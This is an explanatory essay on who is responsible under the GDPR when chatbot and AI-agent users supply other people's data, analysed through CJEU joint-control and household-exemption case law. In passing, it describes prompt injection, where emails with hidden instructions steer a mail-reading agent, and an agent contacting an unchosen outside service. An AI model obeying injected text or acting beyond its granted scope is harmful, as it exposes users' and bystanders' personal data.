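# Who is responsible under European data protection law when users give AI systems other people's data

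## What happens when someone gives an AI system another person's data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. It has applied since 25 May 2018, and the United Kingdom keeps its own version. The regulation puts most of its duties on whoever decides why and how to use someone's data. This works fairly well for a bank and its customer files, but chatbots make that person or organisation harder to identify. Users type in messages from friends, notes about patients and emails from colleagues, and the people in those texts have usually never dealt with the company that receives them. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal in several steps using tools and accounts such as email, can reach such texts without anyone typing them in. The GDPR predates these uses, so answers about who is responsible come from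 courts and from data protection authorities, the national regulators that enforce the regulation, often in cases about older technology.

For example, Anna sends her friend Ben a message that mentions her illness. Ben does not know what to say, so he pastes the message into a chatbot and asks for a considerate reply. Some weeks later, he connects an AI agent to his mailbox to answer routine mail and make bookings. The mailbox contains years of emails from Anna and everyone else who has written to him, and Anna does not learn about the chatbot or the agent.

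Ben is the user. The provider is the company that offers the chatbot or agent, and the developer is the company that trained the model inside it. Often one company is both. A deployer is an organisation that uses such a system in its own work or offers it to customers. There is no deployer when Ben uses the chatbot at home, but his employer would be one if he did the same thing with the office chatbot. Anna is the affected person, whom the GDPR calls the "data subject". People would ordinarily call her a third party, but in the GDPR that term refers to outsiders and expressly excludes the data subject.

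### Seven operations on Anna's data

In the first step, the input, Ben sends Anna's message from his phone to the provider's servers, where the provider's systems, and in principle some of its staff, can read it. Ben alone chose the message, and he could have removed the mention of the illness. The provider's influence is more general, because it built a text box that accepts anything and wrote any warning that appears beside it.

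Next, the model generates a reply piece by piece from the text it has received. Depending on Ben's request, the reply could be a kind note or a guess at Anna's prognosis. It also depends on the model's training and, normally, on standing instructions from the provider that Ben cannot see. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the company behind an agent and the company behind its model can be different legal entities. If so, a company Ben has never heard of may receive Anna's message at this point.

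Retrieval begins once Ben connects his mailbox. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes this and the later operations in detail. The guide is for organisations and does not cover domestic use, though it notes that domestic use may also have compliance implications. Its technical descriptions therefore apply to Ben's private mailbox more reliably than its legal conclusions do.

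According to the guide, an agent with access to email processes data about its user and about other people who appear in the messages, and much of what it opens may be irrelevant to the task. Suppose Ben asks when he is having dinner with Anna. The agent searches for her name and opens thirty messages, including one about her illness. Ben gave the agent access to his mailbox, but he did not choose which messages it opened. The AEPD names three influences on an agent's behaviour: the developers who design and tune it, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets the goal and decides which tools it may use. For a consumer product, the provider probably also does the deployment team's work.

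The fourth operation is acting on the outside world. The agent books a table and, to be helpful, adds a note about what Anna can no longer eat. The restaurant's booking service now holds information about her health, under its own terms and privacy policy. The AEPD treats such calls to outside tools as partial outputs, and warns that users may not notice them because the calls are not addressed to them. A stranger can also influence the agent by sending Ben an email with hidden instructions, which the agent may follow. This attack is known as prompt injection.

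Anna's data end up in the agent's memory and logs. The agent uses working memory to do its job. Part of it lasts only for the current task, and part persists between sessions and can build up a profile of the user from remembered facts, such as "Ben's friend Anna is ill". Each component also keeps logs of its own activity for security and fault-finding. According to the AEPD, these can hold prompts, the model's inferences and data about people with no connection to the task, and the impact can be greater when the model is another company's service. A provider may give Ben a button that clears the memory, but he is much less likely to have one for the logs, especially those of an outside service.

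The output is the reply that Ben reads. It may repeat what Anna wrote or add something she didn't write, such as a guess that her illness is hereditary. A wrong guess can still be personal data, since the GDPR gives people a right to have "inaccurate personal data" corrected. The provider's filters affect what Ben sees, and Ben then decides whether to send the reply to Anna, to a mutual friend or to no one.

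Finally, the developer may use conversations to train later models. The AEPD distinguishes this from the "learning" that people attribute to agents, which consists of stored memory and leaves the model unchanged. If the developer does train on conversations, the staff and contractors who prepare the data may see Anna's message, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data to later users. Ben gains nothing in particular from this training. He can influence it only through whatever setting the provider offers him, and Anna has no such setting.

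The GDPR contains no such list, and the process could be divided differently. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) also list seven in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book grounded in Indian law, but theirs are states of information: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. They have no separate entry for training. They do say that each state changes the questions about legal basis and retention, which is the reason for dividing the process.

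### The GDPR's terms

The definitions below follow the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of its laws.

| Term | Meaning in the GDPR | Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, Article 4(1) | "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" | Anna's message, even without her name, if the other details point to her |
| Processing, Article 4(2) | Any operation on personal data, such as collecting, storing, consulting, transmitting or erasing them | Ben's pasting, the provider's storing and the agent's reading each count |
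| Controller, Article 4(7) | Whoever, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing | Ben chose to share the message and the provider chose how long to keep it, so either is a candidate |
| Joint controllers, Article 26(1) | Two or more controllers who determine purposes and means together | Ben and the provider, if the pasting counts as a common decision |
| Processor, Article 4(8) | Whoever processes personal data on a controller's behalf | The provider, if Ben uses the chatbot at work and the provider handles the message only as his employer instructs |
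| Special category data, Article 9(1) | Data on health, sex life, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and similar matters, which the article forbids processing unless an exception applies | Anna's illness |

Lawmakers may change some of this. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council must still negotiate the text with the European Parliament.

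Ben may fall outside the regulation. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a natural person's "purely personal or household activity", though the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads this exemption narrowly. The exemption does not cover the companies that serve him. gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities* reproduces a passage in the GDPR's preamble under which the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for such private processing.

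### What a controller owes

A controller needs a legal basis to process personal data. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in their 2019 introduction *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe this as a presumption that using personal data is illegal unless it has a sound basis. Article 6 lists six bases, few of which suit data that someone else hands over, as in Anna's case. Consent must come from Anna, so Ben's click on "I agree" covers only Ben. The contract basis requires that Anna be a party to the contract or have asked for steps before entering one, but the provider's contract is with Ben. The bases for legal obligations, vital interests and public tasks have little to do with a request for a kind reply. The remaining basis is legitimate interests, which allows a controller to process data it needs for its own or someone else's interest, provided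 that Anna's interests and rights do not override that interest.

Information about Anna's illness is health data, so processing it also requires an exception under Article 9(2). The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has manifestly made public, and medical care under professional secrecy, but not legitimate interests. A message to one friend is hard to describe as public, and a consumer chatbot does not provide such care. So a company that counts as controller of the health details in Ben's prompt may have a plausible basis under Article 6 but no obvious exception under Article 9. This gives companies one reason to prefer the role of processor, since the controller must find both the basis and the exception.

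A controller must also tell Anna that it holds her data, unless an exception applies, such as when telling her would take disproportionate effort. On request, it must give her access to the data and erase them, under the conditions in Articles 15 and 17. Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk. Liability for compensation also depends on whether a party is a controller or processor. Under recital 146, each controller or processor involved in the same unlawful processing should be liable to Anna for all of her damage, and can then recover the others' shares from them.

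### Roles follow influence

A controller is whoever in fact determines the purposes and means of processing. A provider's terms of service may make Ben responsible for everything he submits, but they cannot make him the person who decided to train a model on Anna's message. Likewise, under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by determining purposes and means itself becomes a controller "in respect of that processing". The same company can therefore be a processor when it computes a reply for Ben's employer and a controller when it reuses the text for its own purposes. Joint controllers must agree who does what, and the agreement must reflect their real roles, but Article 26(3) lets Anna exercise her rights against each of them regardless of its terms.

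Contracts still matter. Article 28(3) requires one between controller and processor, and a provider that acts only on documented instructions has good evidence that it is a processor. But influence over the processing comes in degrees. Ben decides the purpose of the reply and, apart from choosing the chatbot, almost none of the means. The provider decides nearly all the means and arguably a purpose too, since it offers the service in order to process whatever people bring to it. The definition of a controller requires a party to determine both purposes and means, but does not specify how much of each is enough. The Court of Justice has at times required rather little, as when it found that running a Facebook fan page made someone a joint controller.

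The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems, uses a different set of roles, and the terms are easy to confuse. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Many companies that are only developers in the sense above are therefore providers under the Act. A "deployer" is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". Both terms remain in Chapter I of the Act after the amendments of July 2026, as reproduced in EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The Act does not define "agent", as Nannini and colleagues note.

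The AI Act's roles do not settle who is a controller. Article 3 of the Act uses the GDPR's definition of personal data but defines neither controller nor processor. A developer can be a provider under the AI Act and have no part in processing Anna's message, for instance because a hospital runs the model entirely on its own machines. Ben's position also differs between the two laws. The AI Act does not count him as a deployer at home, and Article 2(10) frees private individuals from deployers' obligations (the clause is reproduced by ETO, which collects AI legislation). The GDPR's household exemption has its own wording and case law. An unpaid volunteer who uses a chatbot to write up parishioners' news for a public website might well be non-professional under the AI Act and still owe the parishioners a controller's duties under the GDPR.

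The AI Act's labels therefore cannot replace examining who decided what about Anna's message, and the answer may change between when Ben pastes the message and when a developer trains on it. Who is the controller of Anna's data in each of the seven operations?

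## A fan page, door-to-door notes and a Like button: how the Court of Justice came to share control

The Court of Justice worked out how to answer that question in three judgments between June 2018 and July 2019, none of which concerned AI. The parties were an education company with a Facebook page, a religious community whose members took notes on the people they visited, and a clothing shop with a Like button on its website. Each argued that someone else did the processing, and each had little or no access to the data.

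All three cases arose under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. The directive defined a controller in practically the same words, and the Court of Justice (CJEU) has since applied its reasoning to the GDPR. In each case a national court had asked the CJEU questions about EU law. The CJEU's answer binds the national courts, but the national court still decides the dispute, so the CJEU often writes only that a party "appears" to be a controller.

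### The fan page

Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German company, promoted its courses on a Facebook fan page, an account that a business or individual opens to address the public. When someone visited the page, Facebook stored a cookie on their device. The cookie stayed active for two years and held a unique code that could be matched with the data of registered Facebook users. Facebook used the data it collected to produce anonymous statistics about visitors, which it gave the company free of charge under non-negotiable terms. Neither company told visitors about the cookies. In November 2011 the state data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein ordered Wirtschaftsakademie to deactivate the page.

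The company argued that the authority should have acted against Facebook instead, and two German courts agreed. Germany's Federal Administrative Court also thought the company was not a controller, but it asked the CJEU whether the authority could still hold the company liable for choosing a supplier that broke the law. In its judgment (C-210/16, reprinted in the CEEMC (2019) moot court case bundle), the CJEU questioned the view that the company was not a controller and examined the issue itself.

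The Court started from Facebook, which everyone accepted was a controller and which primarily determined the purposes and means of the processing. It also accepted that merely using a social network does not make someone jointly responsible for what the network does with data. But the company had done more than that. By creating a page, it gave Facebook the opportunity to place cookies on the devices of everyone who visited, including people without a Facebook account. It also set parameters for the processing, because Facebook's filters let a page administrator choose the criteria for the statistics and designate the categories of people whose data Facebook would use. An administrator could ask for the age, sex, occupation and buying habits of its audience. The Court concluded that the company took part in determining the purposes and means, and was therefore a joint controller with Facebook.

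The Court held the company jointly responsible even though it received only anonymous figures. Where several operators are jointly responsible, the directive does not "require each of them to have access to the personal data concerned". Using Facebook's platform did not excuse the company either. In its press release, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), the Court linked the result to more complete protection for visitors. The judgment says the administrator's responsibility appears "even greater" towards visitors without a Facebook account, because merely opening the page starts the processing of their data.

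The stronger part of this reasoning is that the company gave Facebook a way to collect other people's data. The choice of parameters matters less. It shaped the statistics, but Facebook's cookies also served its own advertising, and Facebook would presumably have placed them whatever filters the company chose.

The Court added that joint responsibility need not be equal, a qualification it has repeated ever since. The parties may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so the level of each party's responsibility depends on all the circumstances. The Court did not explain what a smaller share would involve. TELFA, an alliance of law firms, noted that an administrator might now argue that it is formally a controller but has almost no influence in practice, and that the effect of this argument is unclear.

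### The door-to-door notes

Five weeks later, the Court applied the same idea to an organisation that supplied no technology. *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat — uskonnollinen yhdyskunta* (C-25/17, 2018) was a case between Finland's data protection supervisor and the country's Jehovah's Witnesses community.

Members who preached from door to door wrote down people's names and addresses and what they learned about their beliefs and families. They used the notes to prepare for a second visit, and the people concerned did not know the notes existed. The community had published guidance on note-taking in one of its magazines. It used maps to divide areas among the preachers, and it kept records of who preached and how many publications they had handed out. Its congregations kept a list of people who did not want visits. The community had also once provided forms for the notes, but it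 stopped on the supervisor's recommendation.

In September 2013 Finland's Data Protection Board prohibited the community from collecting data in this way unless it met the requirements of Finnish data protection law. The board regarded both the community and its members as controllers. The administrative court in Helsinki annulled the decision because it did not consider the community a controller. The community said that it did not require anyone to take notes, and that it did not know what the notes contained or who had written them. On appeal, Finland's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether a body could be a controller of notes that only its members could read, and whether it must have ordered their collection in writing.

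There was a good argument for the community. Its members decided when to write something down, what to write and what to do with it later. The CJEU accepted this, but looked at the wider activity in which the members took their notes. The community organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. The notes helped it spread its faith, and it knew in general terms that members took them. The Court held that someone who "exerts influence over the processing of personal data, for his own purposes", and so takes part in determining the purposes and means, may be a controller. On that test the community appeared to be a controller jointly with its members, without access to the notes and without written instructions. (The Court also ruled that the preaching was not a purely personal activity outside the law.)

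This ruling bears on chatbots because their users, like the preachers, decide for themselves what to record about other people. An organisation that arranges the activity does not escape responsibility just because individuals make those choices. However, the evidence of organisation in the Finnish case was unusually extensive, including maps, records, published guidance and, formerly, forms. A company that offers a general tool and has no interest in what people write about others exerts much less influence, and the Court did not say how much influence is enough.

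### The Like button

Fashion ID, an online clothing retailer, had placed Facebook's Like button on its website. When a visitor opened the site, their browser requested the button from Facebook's server and sent it an IP address and technical details about the browser. This happened whether or not the visitor clicked the button, had a Facebook account or knew about the transfer. Fashion ID could not control what the browser sent or what Facebook did with the data.

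Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued for an injunction because the shop transmitted visitors' data without informing them or getting their consent. It won in part before the Regional Court in Düsseldorf. Fashion ID appealed, and Facebook Ireland joined the case on its side. The appeal court asked the CJEU whether someone who embeds such code is a controller even if they cannot influence the processing. It also worried that, because website owners do not know what the other company will do with the data, a duty to inform visitors about it would in practice amount to a ban on embedding anything.

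In *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (2019) (C-40/17), the Court relied on the definition of processing as "any operation or set of operations", which means that processing can consist of several operations at different stages. Following its Advocate General, the independent adviser who gives an opinion before the judges decide, the Court held that a party is a joint controller only for the operations whose purposes and means it jointly determines. It is not a controller of earlier or later operations for which it determines neither, though national law may still make it liable on other grounds.

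The judges then considered the collection and transmission of visitors' data. On the means, Fashion ID had embedded the button knowing that it collected and transmitted data, and had a "decisive influence" because the transmission would not have taken place without the button. On the purposes, the shop wanted its goods to be more visible on Facebook, and Facebook wanted the data for its own business. The Court reasoned that Facebook got to use the data in return for the publicity, so the operations served the economic interests of both. Fashion ID and Facebook therefore appeared to be joint controllers of the collection and transmission. But it seemed "impossible" that the shop determined what Facebook did with the data after receiving them, so the shop was not a controller for that later processing.

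The duties are divided in the same way. If the parties rely on legitimate interests, each needs a legitimate interest of its own in the collection and transmission. If they need consent, the shop must obtain it, because the visit to its website starts the processing and Facebook becomes involved only later. The consent the shop obtains and the information it must give cover only the operations for which it is a controller.

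The ruling only partly addresses the appeal court's concern. The shop does not have to explain what Facebook does with the data later, but it must describe the transmission when the data are collected, so it has to know enough about it to do so. Where consent is necessary, a button that loads automatically when the page opens sends data too early, before the visitor can consent.

### Influence without data or a contract

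Two later judgments apply this reasoning under the GDPR itself. IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, writes rules for recording whether internet users consent to the use of their data. The record is a string of characters that websites and advertisers share. According to IAB Europe, the Belgian data protection authority decided in February 2022 that the association was a joint controller of these strings and of what others later did based on them.

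The Court of Justice accepted only the first part, provided the Belgian court confirmed the facts. *CJEU Case C-604/22 / Judgment* (2024), reproduced by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, makes the association a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so determines the purposes and means together with its members, even without direct access to the data. Its joint control does not extend "automatically" to later processing for targeted advertising. Besides technical specifications, the association's rules set out in detail how to store and disseminate the data, so a body that publishes only a file format might avoid joint control.

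The other case, C-683/21, began with a Lithuanian app that collected data in April and May 2020 on people who had been in contact with COVID-19 patients. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU's Advocate General issues opinion on concept of controller*, Lithuania's National Public Health Centre asked a company to develop the app and gave instructions for it, intending to buy it later. The company released the app, naming both itself and the centre as controllers, but the purchase fell through. The centre had never formally approved the app or processed any of the data, and the two had no agreement about the processing. The Lithuanian regulator fined both the centre and the company.

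In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023) the Court held that joint control does not require a formal arrangement. A common decision is enough, and so are converging decisions (SCL, *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR*), which are separate choices that complement one another (European Law Blog, 2024). The GDPR requires joint controllers to make an arrangement, but that duty follows from joint control and is not a condition for it.

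These cases also weaken an early objection to the fan page ruling. In *What is next after the ECJ ruling on joint control*, the law firm Bird & Bird reasoned that the Court was probably not describing joint control in the GDPR's sense if the parties' responsibility could be unequal. The Court has since used the GDPR's term, "joint controllers", and repeated that their responsibility may be unequal.

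### A shop with another company's chatbot

Suppose a clothing shop adds a chat window to its website. Another company supplies the chatbot and runs it on its own servers. Ben tells the chatbot that he wants a dressing gown for Anna, who is coming home after an operation, and types her name and address for delivery. The shop is the deployer and the other company is the provider. None of the five judgments involved a chatbot, so their reasoning applies here only by analogy.

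Processing starts before Ben types anything. If the chat window loads from the provider's server, Ben's browser sends that server his IP address and technical details, as it would for a Like button. The shop is then a controller for the collection and transmission of Ben's data. The provider is a joint controller if it uses the data for its own purposes, as Facebook did. If it only carries out the shop's instructions, it is a processor and the shop bears the controller's duties alone.

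The input is Ben's message about Anna. The provider would not have received it without the shop's chat window, so the shop has the kind of influence that Fashion ID had. The shop also has a purpose, selling a dressing gown. The case for treating it as a controller is strong for the name and address, which it needs for delivery, but less clear for the operation, which it did not ask about.

The shop probably has more influence over how the reply is generated than the fan page operator, the Jehovah's Witnesses community or Fashion ID had over the processing in their cases. Fashion ID could not shape what Facebook did, but a shop can usually write standing instructions for its chatbot, such as to ask who a present is for or to ignore medical details. These instructions resemble the fan page's parameters, except that they directly affect how the system handles Anna's data. Even a shop that accepts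 the provider's default settings has decided why the chatbot should reply to customers.

The same reasoning applies when the chatbot retrieves data or acts on it. If it searches the shop's order records and finds that Ben has sent Anna something before, it uses records for which the shop is already a controller, through access the shop gave it. If it sends Anna's address to a courier, it is fulfilling an order for the shop. The provider built the mechanism but has no evident purpose of its own in either step.

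Responsibility for memory and logs is likely to be split. The shop may want transcripts to deal with complaints, and is the controller for that storage. The provider may keep its own logs to detect attacks, and if it alone decides what to log and for how long, it looks like a controller of those logs. The shop is also responsible for the chatbot's output. If the chatbot guesses that Anna has had breast cancer surgery and recommends suitable clothing, the shop did not foresee that recommendation, but it put the chatbot there to make recommendations.

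Training is closest to what Facebook did with the data after the transmission. If the provider trains its models on the conversations for its own benefit, and the shop determines neither the purposes nor the means, the provider alone is the controller. The shop must still justify handing Anna's data to a company that will reuse them. Its position is worse if it agreed to the training in return for a lower price, an exchange like the one in *Fashion ID*, where Facebook got data and Fashion ID got publicity. A regulator might argue that such a shop helped to determine the purpose of the training. The *IAB Europe* ruling excludes only automatic responsibility for later processing, which leaves room for this argument on the right facts.

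### Where the comparison with a Like button breaks down

A Like button transmits data without anyone choosing to send them, but Ben chose what to tell the shop's chatbot and could have left out Anna's operation. The shop might therefore argue that it did not have decisive influence over the sentence about the operation. The best counterargument is the Finnish case, in which the preachers also chose what to write. But their notes directly served the community's goal, whereas Anna's operation is of no use to a shop that only wants to know her size.

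Much may depend on how the chat window is designed. If it asks for an order number, the shop has little responsibility when a customer volunteers a friend's diagnosis. If it invites customers to describe the person they are shopping for, the shop is encouraging them to supply data about others, much as the community encouraged its members. Most chat windows fall between these two, with an empty box that accepts anything, and the shop knows in general terms that people will sometimes write about others. In the Finnish case, general knowledge was one element of the reasoning, alongside organisation and coordination, so it would be a stretch to base joint control on it alone.

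The comparison also fails because the data are about someone other than the user. Fashion ID could ask its visitors for consent because the data were theirs. Ben cannot consent for Anna, and the shop cannot ask her first because it has no contact with her before he presses "send". Legitimate interests may justify processing her name and address, but not the information about her operation, which is health data. The Court thought a website's responsibility was greater towards people who had no relationship with Facebook. Anna has no relationship with the shop, so her claim to protection is at least as strong, but the shop has fewer ways to meet it.

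So a shop in this position can do little except keep such data out or delete them quickly. It could warn users before they type, filter out health details before the text reaches the provider, forbid the provider to train on it, and delete transcripts after a short time. The shop would still be a controller, but it would have less processing to justify.

The rule in *Fashion ID* is also hard to apply to AI agents, because it requires someone to have determined the purposes and means of each operation. Say the shop's chatbot can act by itself, and Ben asks it to sort out a return for Anna. It might search her past orders, write to the courier and check her address with an outside map service that nobody at the shop had thought of. The agent cannot be the controller, because a controller must be a person, an authority or some other body. The shop can say that it never chose the map service,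 and the provider can say that it never knew about the return.

If both were right, no one would be the controller of the transmission to the map service. The Court is unlikely to accept this, because it reads the definition broadly to give people "effective and complete protection". It could find that the decision was made earlier, when the shop gave the agent a task and access to its records and the provider built an agent able to contact outside services. These separate choices complement each other, as in the Lithuanian case. The ruling on the preachers also supports this view, because the community did not have to order any particular note to be a controller. Still, the organisations in both cases had influenced a fairly specific activity. The more open-ended an agent's task and the more tools it has, the harder it becomes to say that anyone determined the purpose of a particular step.

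### Does this make almost everyone a controller?

Critics objected early that the Court was defining controllers too broadly. The day after the Finnish ruling, SCL's *Door-to-door Preaching and Classification as a Data Controller* (2018) suggested that the Court arguably supported an "Oprah effect", in which everyone who touches data becomes a controller, though it found the Court's remarks more nuanced than that. In *Fashion ID*, Advocate General Bobek joked that it had once been cool to be on a social network, then cool not to be on one, and that "[n]owadays, it appears to be a crime to be on one" (quoted in The Fashion Law, *Germany’s Fashion ID at the Center of “Landmark” Privacy Ruling*).

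Urquhart and Chen (2020) apply the objection to the home in *On the Principle of Accountability*. They argue that the broader notion of joint control, together with a narrower household exemption, may turn people with smart devices into "domestic data controllers" alongside the manufacturers. A teenager could then ask his father to erase footage from the family's camera, or a grandparent could ask a daughter what the smart fridge has recorded. These people have authority at home but none of the staff, records or procedures that companies use to show they comply. If responsibility is shared among many people who cannot fulfil it, the affected person may gain little.

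The Court answers that joint controllers with less influence over the processing have fewer duties. This is most convincing when a controller's duties are limited to the operations it influences. Fashion ID, for example, had to inform visitors only about the transmission of their data, which is a definite and manageable task. The Court also held that merely using a social network does not make someone a joint controller.

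The reply is less convincing within a single operation. The Court has repeatedly said that controllers may bear different degrees of responsibility, but a controller either has a legal basis or it does not. Fashion ID's small influence over Facebook did not make it easier to establish a legitimate interest in transmitting the data. The same is true of the shop and Anna's health data. Having little influence may not reduce compensation either, since under recital 146 each controller should be liable for the full damage. The degree of influence can matter more when a regulator decides whom to pursue or how large a fine to impose, but a small website owner can hardly plan around that.

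The lower limit is also hard to apply to Ben. An ordinary Facebook user hands over mainly his own data, but when Ben pastes Anna's message into a chatbot, he gives the provider data about someone else that it would not otherwise have had. In this he resembles the owner of the fan page more than its visitors. He also chose the chatbot and used it for his own purpose, which was to write a considerate reply. On the Court's reasoning, there is a reasonable argument that Ben is a controller of the input, perhaps jointly with the provider, unless the household exemption takes him outside the GDPR.

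## A parish website, a security camera and a voice assistant: when a private user falls outside the law

The household exemption in Article 2(2)(c) excludes from the GDPR what a natural person does with personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". If Ben's use of the chatbot qualifies, he needs no legal basis for pasting Anna's message, does not have to tell her about it and can ignore a request to delete it, however much influence he had over the processing. Only human beings can rely on the exemption, so it does not cover the chatbot's provider or Ben's employer.

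Recital 18 describes a purely personal or household activity as one with "no connection to a professional or commercial activity". Such activities could include correspondence, keeping addresses, and related "social networking and online activity". The regulation still covers the companies whose tools people use at home, because it "applies to controllers or processors which provide the means for processing personal data" for these activities. The recital does not list those companies' duties, and while it can guide the reading of the articles, it cannot create obligations of its own.

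The 1995 directive had the same exemption in almost the same words. Its recital on the exemption gave only correspondence and records of addresses as examples, and did not mention social networks or the companies that provide the means of processing. The Court of Justice developed its interpretation of the exemption under the directive, starting with a case about a church volunteer's home page.

### The parish pages

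Bodil Lindqvist was a maintenance worker who also prepared parishioners for confirmation in the Swedish parish of Alseda. She had taken a computer course that required her to build a home page. At the end of 1998, she used her own computer at home to make web pages with information her parishioners might need. The administrator of the Swedish Church's website linked to them at her request. The pages introduced her and 18 colleagues, some by their full names, and described their jobs and hobbies in a mildly humorous way. Many entries included telephone numbers or family circumstances. She also wrote that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds.

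Mrs Lindqvist had not told her colleagues about the pages or notified the Swedish data protection authority. She took the pages down when she learned that some colleagues disliked them. A prosecutor still charged her, and a district court fined her 4,000 kronor, about 450 euros according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003). She accepted the facts but denied committing an offence. The court of appeal then asked the CJEU, among other things, whether a private home page fell outside the directive if anyone who knew its address could open it.

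Mrs Lindqvist argued that EU law does not cover people who make web pages in their free time, without profit, because they are not engaged in economic activity. The European Commission answered that a general exclusion for non-commercial pages would be hard to define and might protect pages made to disparage particular people. The Swedish and Dutch governments argued that the pages fell outside the household exemption because someone who publishes on the internet informs an indeterminate number of people.

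In *Criminal proceedings against Bodil Lindqvist* (2003) the Court agreed with the two governments on this point. It held that the directive's separate exception for activities outside EU law covered state activities such as defence and criminal justice. It then inferred from the examples of correspondence and address records that the household exemption covers only activities in the course of people's private or family life, which was "clearly not the case" with publication on the internet to "an indefinite number of people".

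The Court dealt with this in only two short paragraphs, without taking into account several facts that might have helped Mrs Lindqvist. She had worked at home, unpaid, and meant no harm. The Court also did not ask how many people had opened the pages.

The Court also held that the sentence about the foot was health data, because that term covers all aspects of a person's physical and mental health. It left the Swedish courts to balance data protection against freedom of expression.

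### The camera under the eaves

In October 2007 František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his family's home in the Czech Republic, after unknown people had attacked the family for years and repeatedly broken the windows. The camera could not turn, and it filmed the entrance to his house, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. It recorded to a hard disk that overwrote the oldest material when full, with no screen for live viewing. Only Mr Ryneš had direct access to the recordings, and he did not publish them.

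Within two days someone broke another window with a catapult. Mr Ryneš gave the police the recording, which made it possible to identify two suspects. One of them then asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Mr Ryneš had broken the law as a controller because he had recorded passers-by and his neighbours' visitors without consent, had not informed them, and had not reported the system to the office. He lost in the Prague City Court and appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court. That court found that the member states disagreed about such cameras, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*. Austria, Spain and Belgium, for example, applied data protection law to them, while the British regulator had decided not to.

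In December 2014 the CJEU ruled that courts must read the household exemption narrowly, because the right to privacy requires that exceptions to data protection go only as far as strictly necessary. The Court found support in the word "purely", which excludes activities that are only partly personal. Mr Ryneš could not rely on the exemption because his camera covered a public space, "even partially", and was therefore directed outwards from his private setting. His reason for filming made no difference at this stage.

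The Court pointed out, though, that the directive allowed the Czech authorities to take into account his legitimate interest in protecting his family and property, and that it had exceptions to the duty to inform. A householder who loses the exemption can therefore still act lawfully, but he has to justify his conduct.

One sentence of the judgment helps Ben considerably. In it, the Court confirmed that correspondence and keeping an address book are purely personal or household activities even if they "incidentally concern" other people's private lives. A letter about a friend's divorce falls outside data protection law, and the Court evidently wanted to keep it there.

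### A police station and strangers' doorsteps

In *Buivids* (2019) (C-345/17), the Court applied the parish ruling to a video. Sergejs Buivids filmed police officers in a Latvian police station while he was making a statement in proceedings against him. He posted the video on YouTube to expose what he considered unlawful conduct. Latvia's data protection authority found that he should have told the officers why he was filming, and asked him to take the video down. Latvia's Supreme Court asked whether the directive applied to a single recording, since data protection mainly concerns large-scale processing. The CJEU held that the directive applies to "any operation", even a single one. The exemption did not cover Mr Buivids because he had not restricted access to the video, so an indefinite number of people could see it.

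He might still have qualified for the more lenient rules on journalism, although he was not a journalist, if his sole purpose was to inform the public. The Court left that question to the Latvian judges. The point about frequency matters more for Ben. He cannot escape the GDPR by arguing that he pasted only one message, so he needs the household exemption.

The Finnish case about door-to-door preaching (C-25/17) concerned notes that nobody had put on the internet. The community's members wrote about other people's beliefs and families, which are personal matters in the ordinary sense. But the Court held that "personal or household" describes the activity of the person who processes the data, not the person the data are about. Courthouse News quotes its conclusion that preaching "extends beyond the private sphere" of the preacher. The preachers were visiting strangers to spread their faith,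 and they used the notes for that purpose. Freedom of religion protected the preaching but did not make it a household matter. By the same reasoning, whether the exemption covers Ben depends on what he was doing with Anna's message, not on how intimate it was.

Critics think the Court has gone too far. According to SCL's *Buivids*, the ruling on Mr Ryneš confused the subject of the processing with its purpose, and the ruling on Mr Buivids extended the mistake. On this view, a man who films the street to protect his windows has a household purpose, even if he records passers-by. This is a fair objection to the camera ruling, because the footage was not made public. It is weaker against the rulings about publication, because if purpose decided everything, someone could publish a neighbour's medical history as a hobby, and the neighbour would have no rights under data protection law.

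### The yacht club

In July 2026 the English High Court had to apply the household exemption in Article 2(2)(a) of the UK GDPR to group chats. Two former committee members of the Greenwich Yacht Club had fallen out over the mooring fees for a Dutch barge. The defendant accused the claimant, a former commodore, of getting preferential rates, though an independent investigation had found this to be untrue. He made his case in the club's WhatsApp group, on its Facebook feed and on a website called "Barge-Gate". The claimant sued for harassment, breach of confidence, misuse of private information and breach of the UK GDPR.

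In *Phillips v Oloffs*, Mrs Justice Hill accepted that the exemption covered the posts on WhatsApp and Facebook. Information Rights and Wrongs' *The extent of the purely personal and household carve-out* quotes the judgment's description of the groups as "entirely internal to the private members of the Club". The exemption did not cover the website, despite its small readership, because anyone could open it, and there she relied on the ruling about Mrs Lindqvist's pages. 5 Essex Chambers' *Data law not always plain sailing* (2026) describes the site as amateurish and self-funded, with a handful of visitors, and concludes that the medium matters as well as the content and motive.

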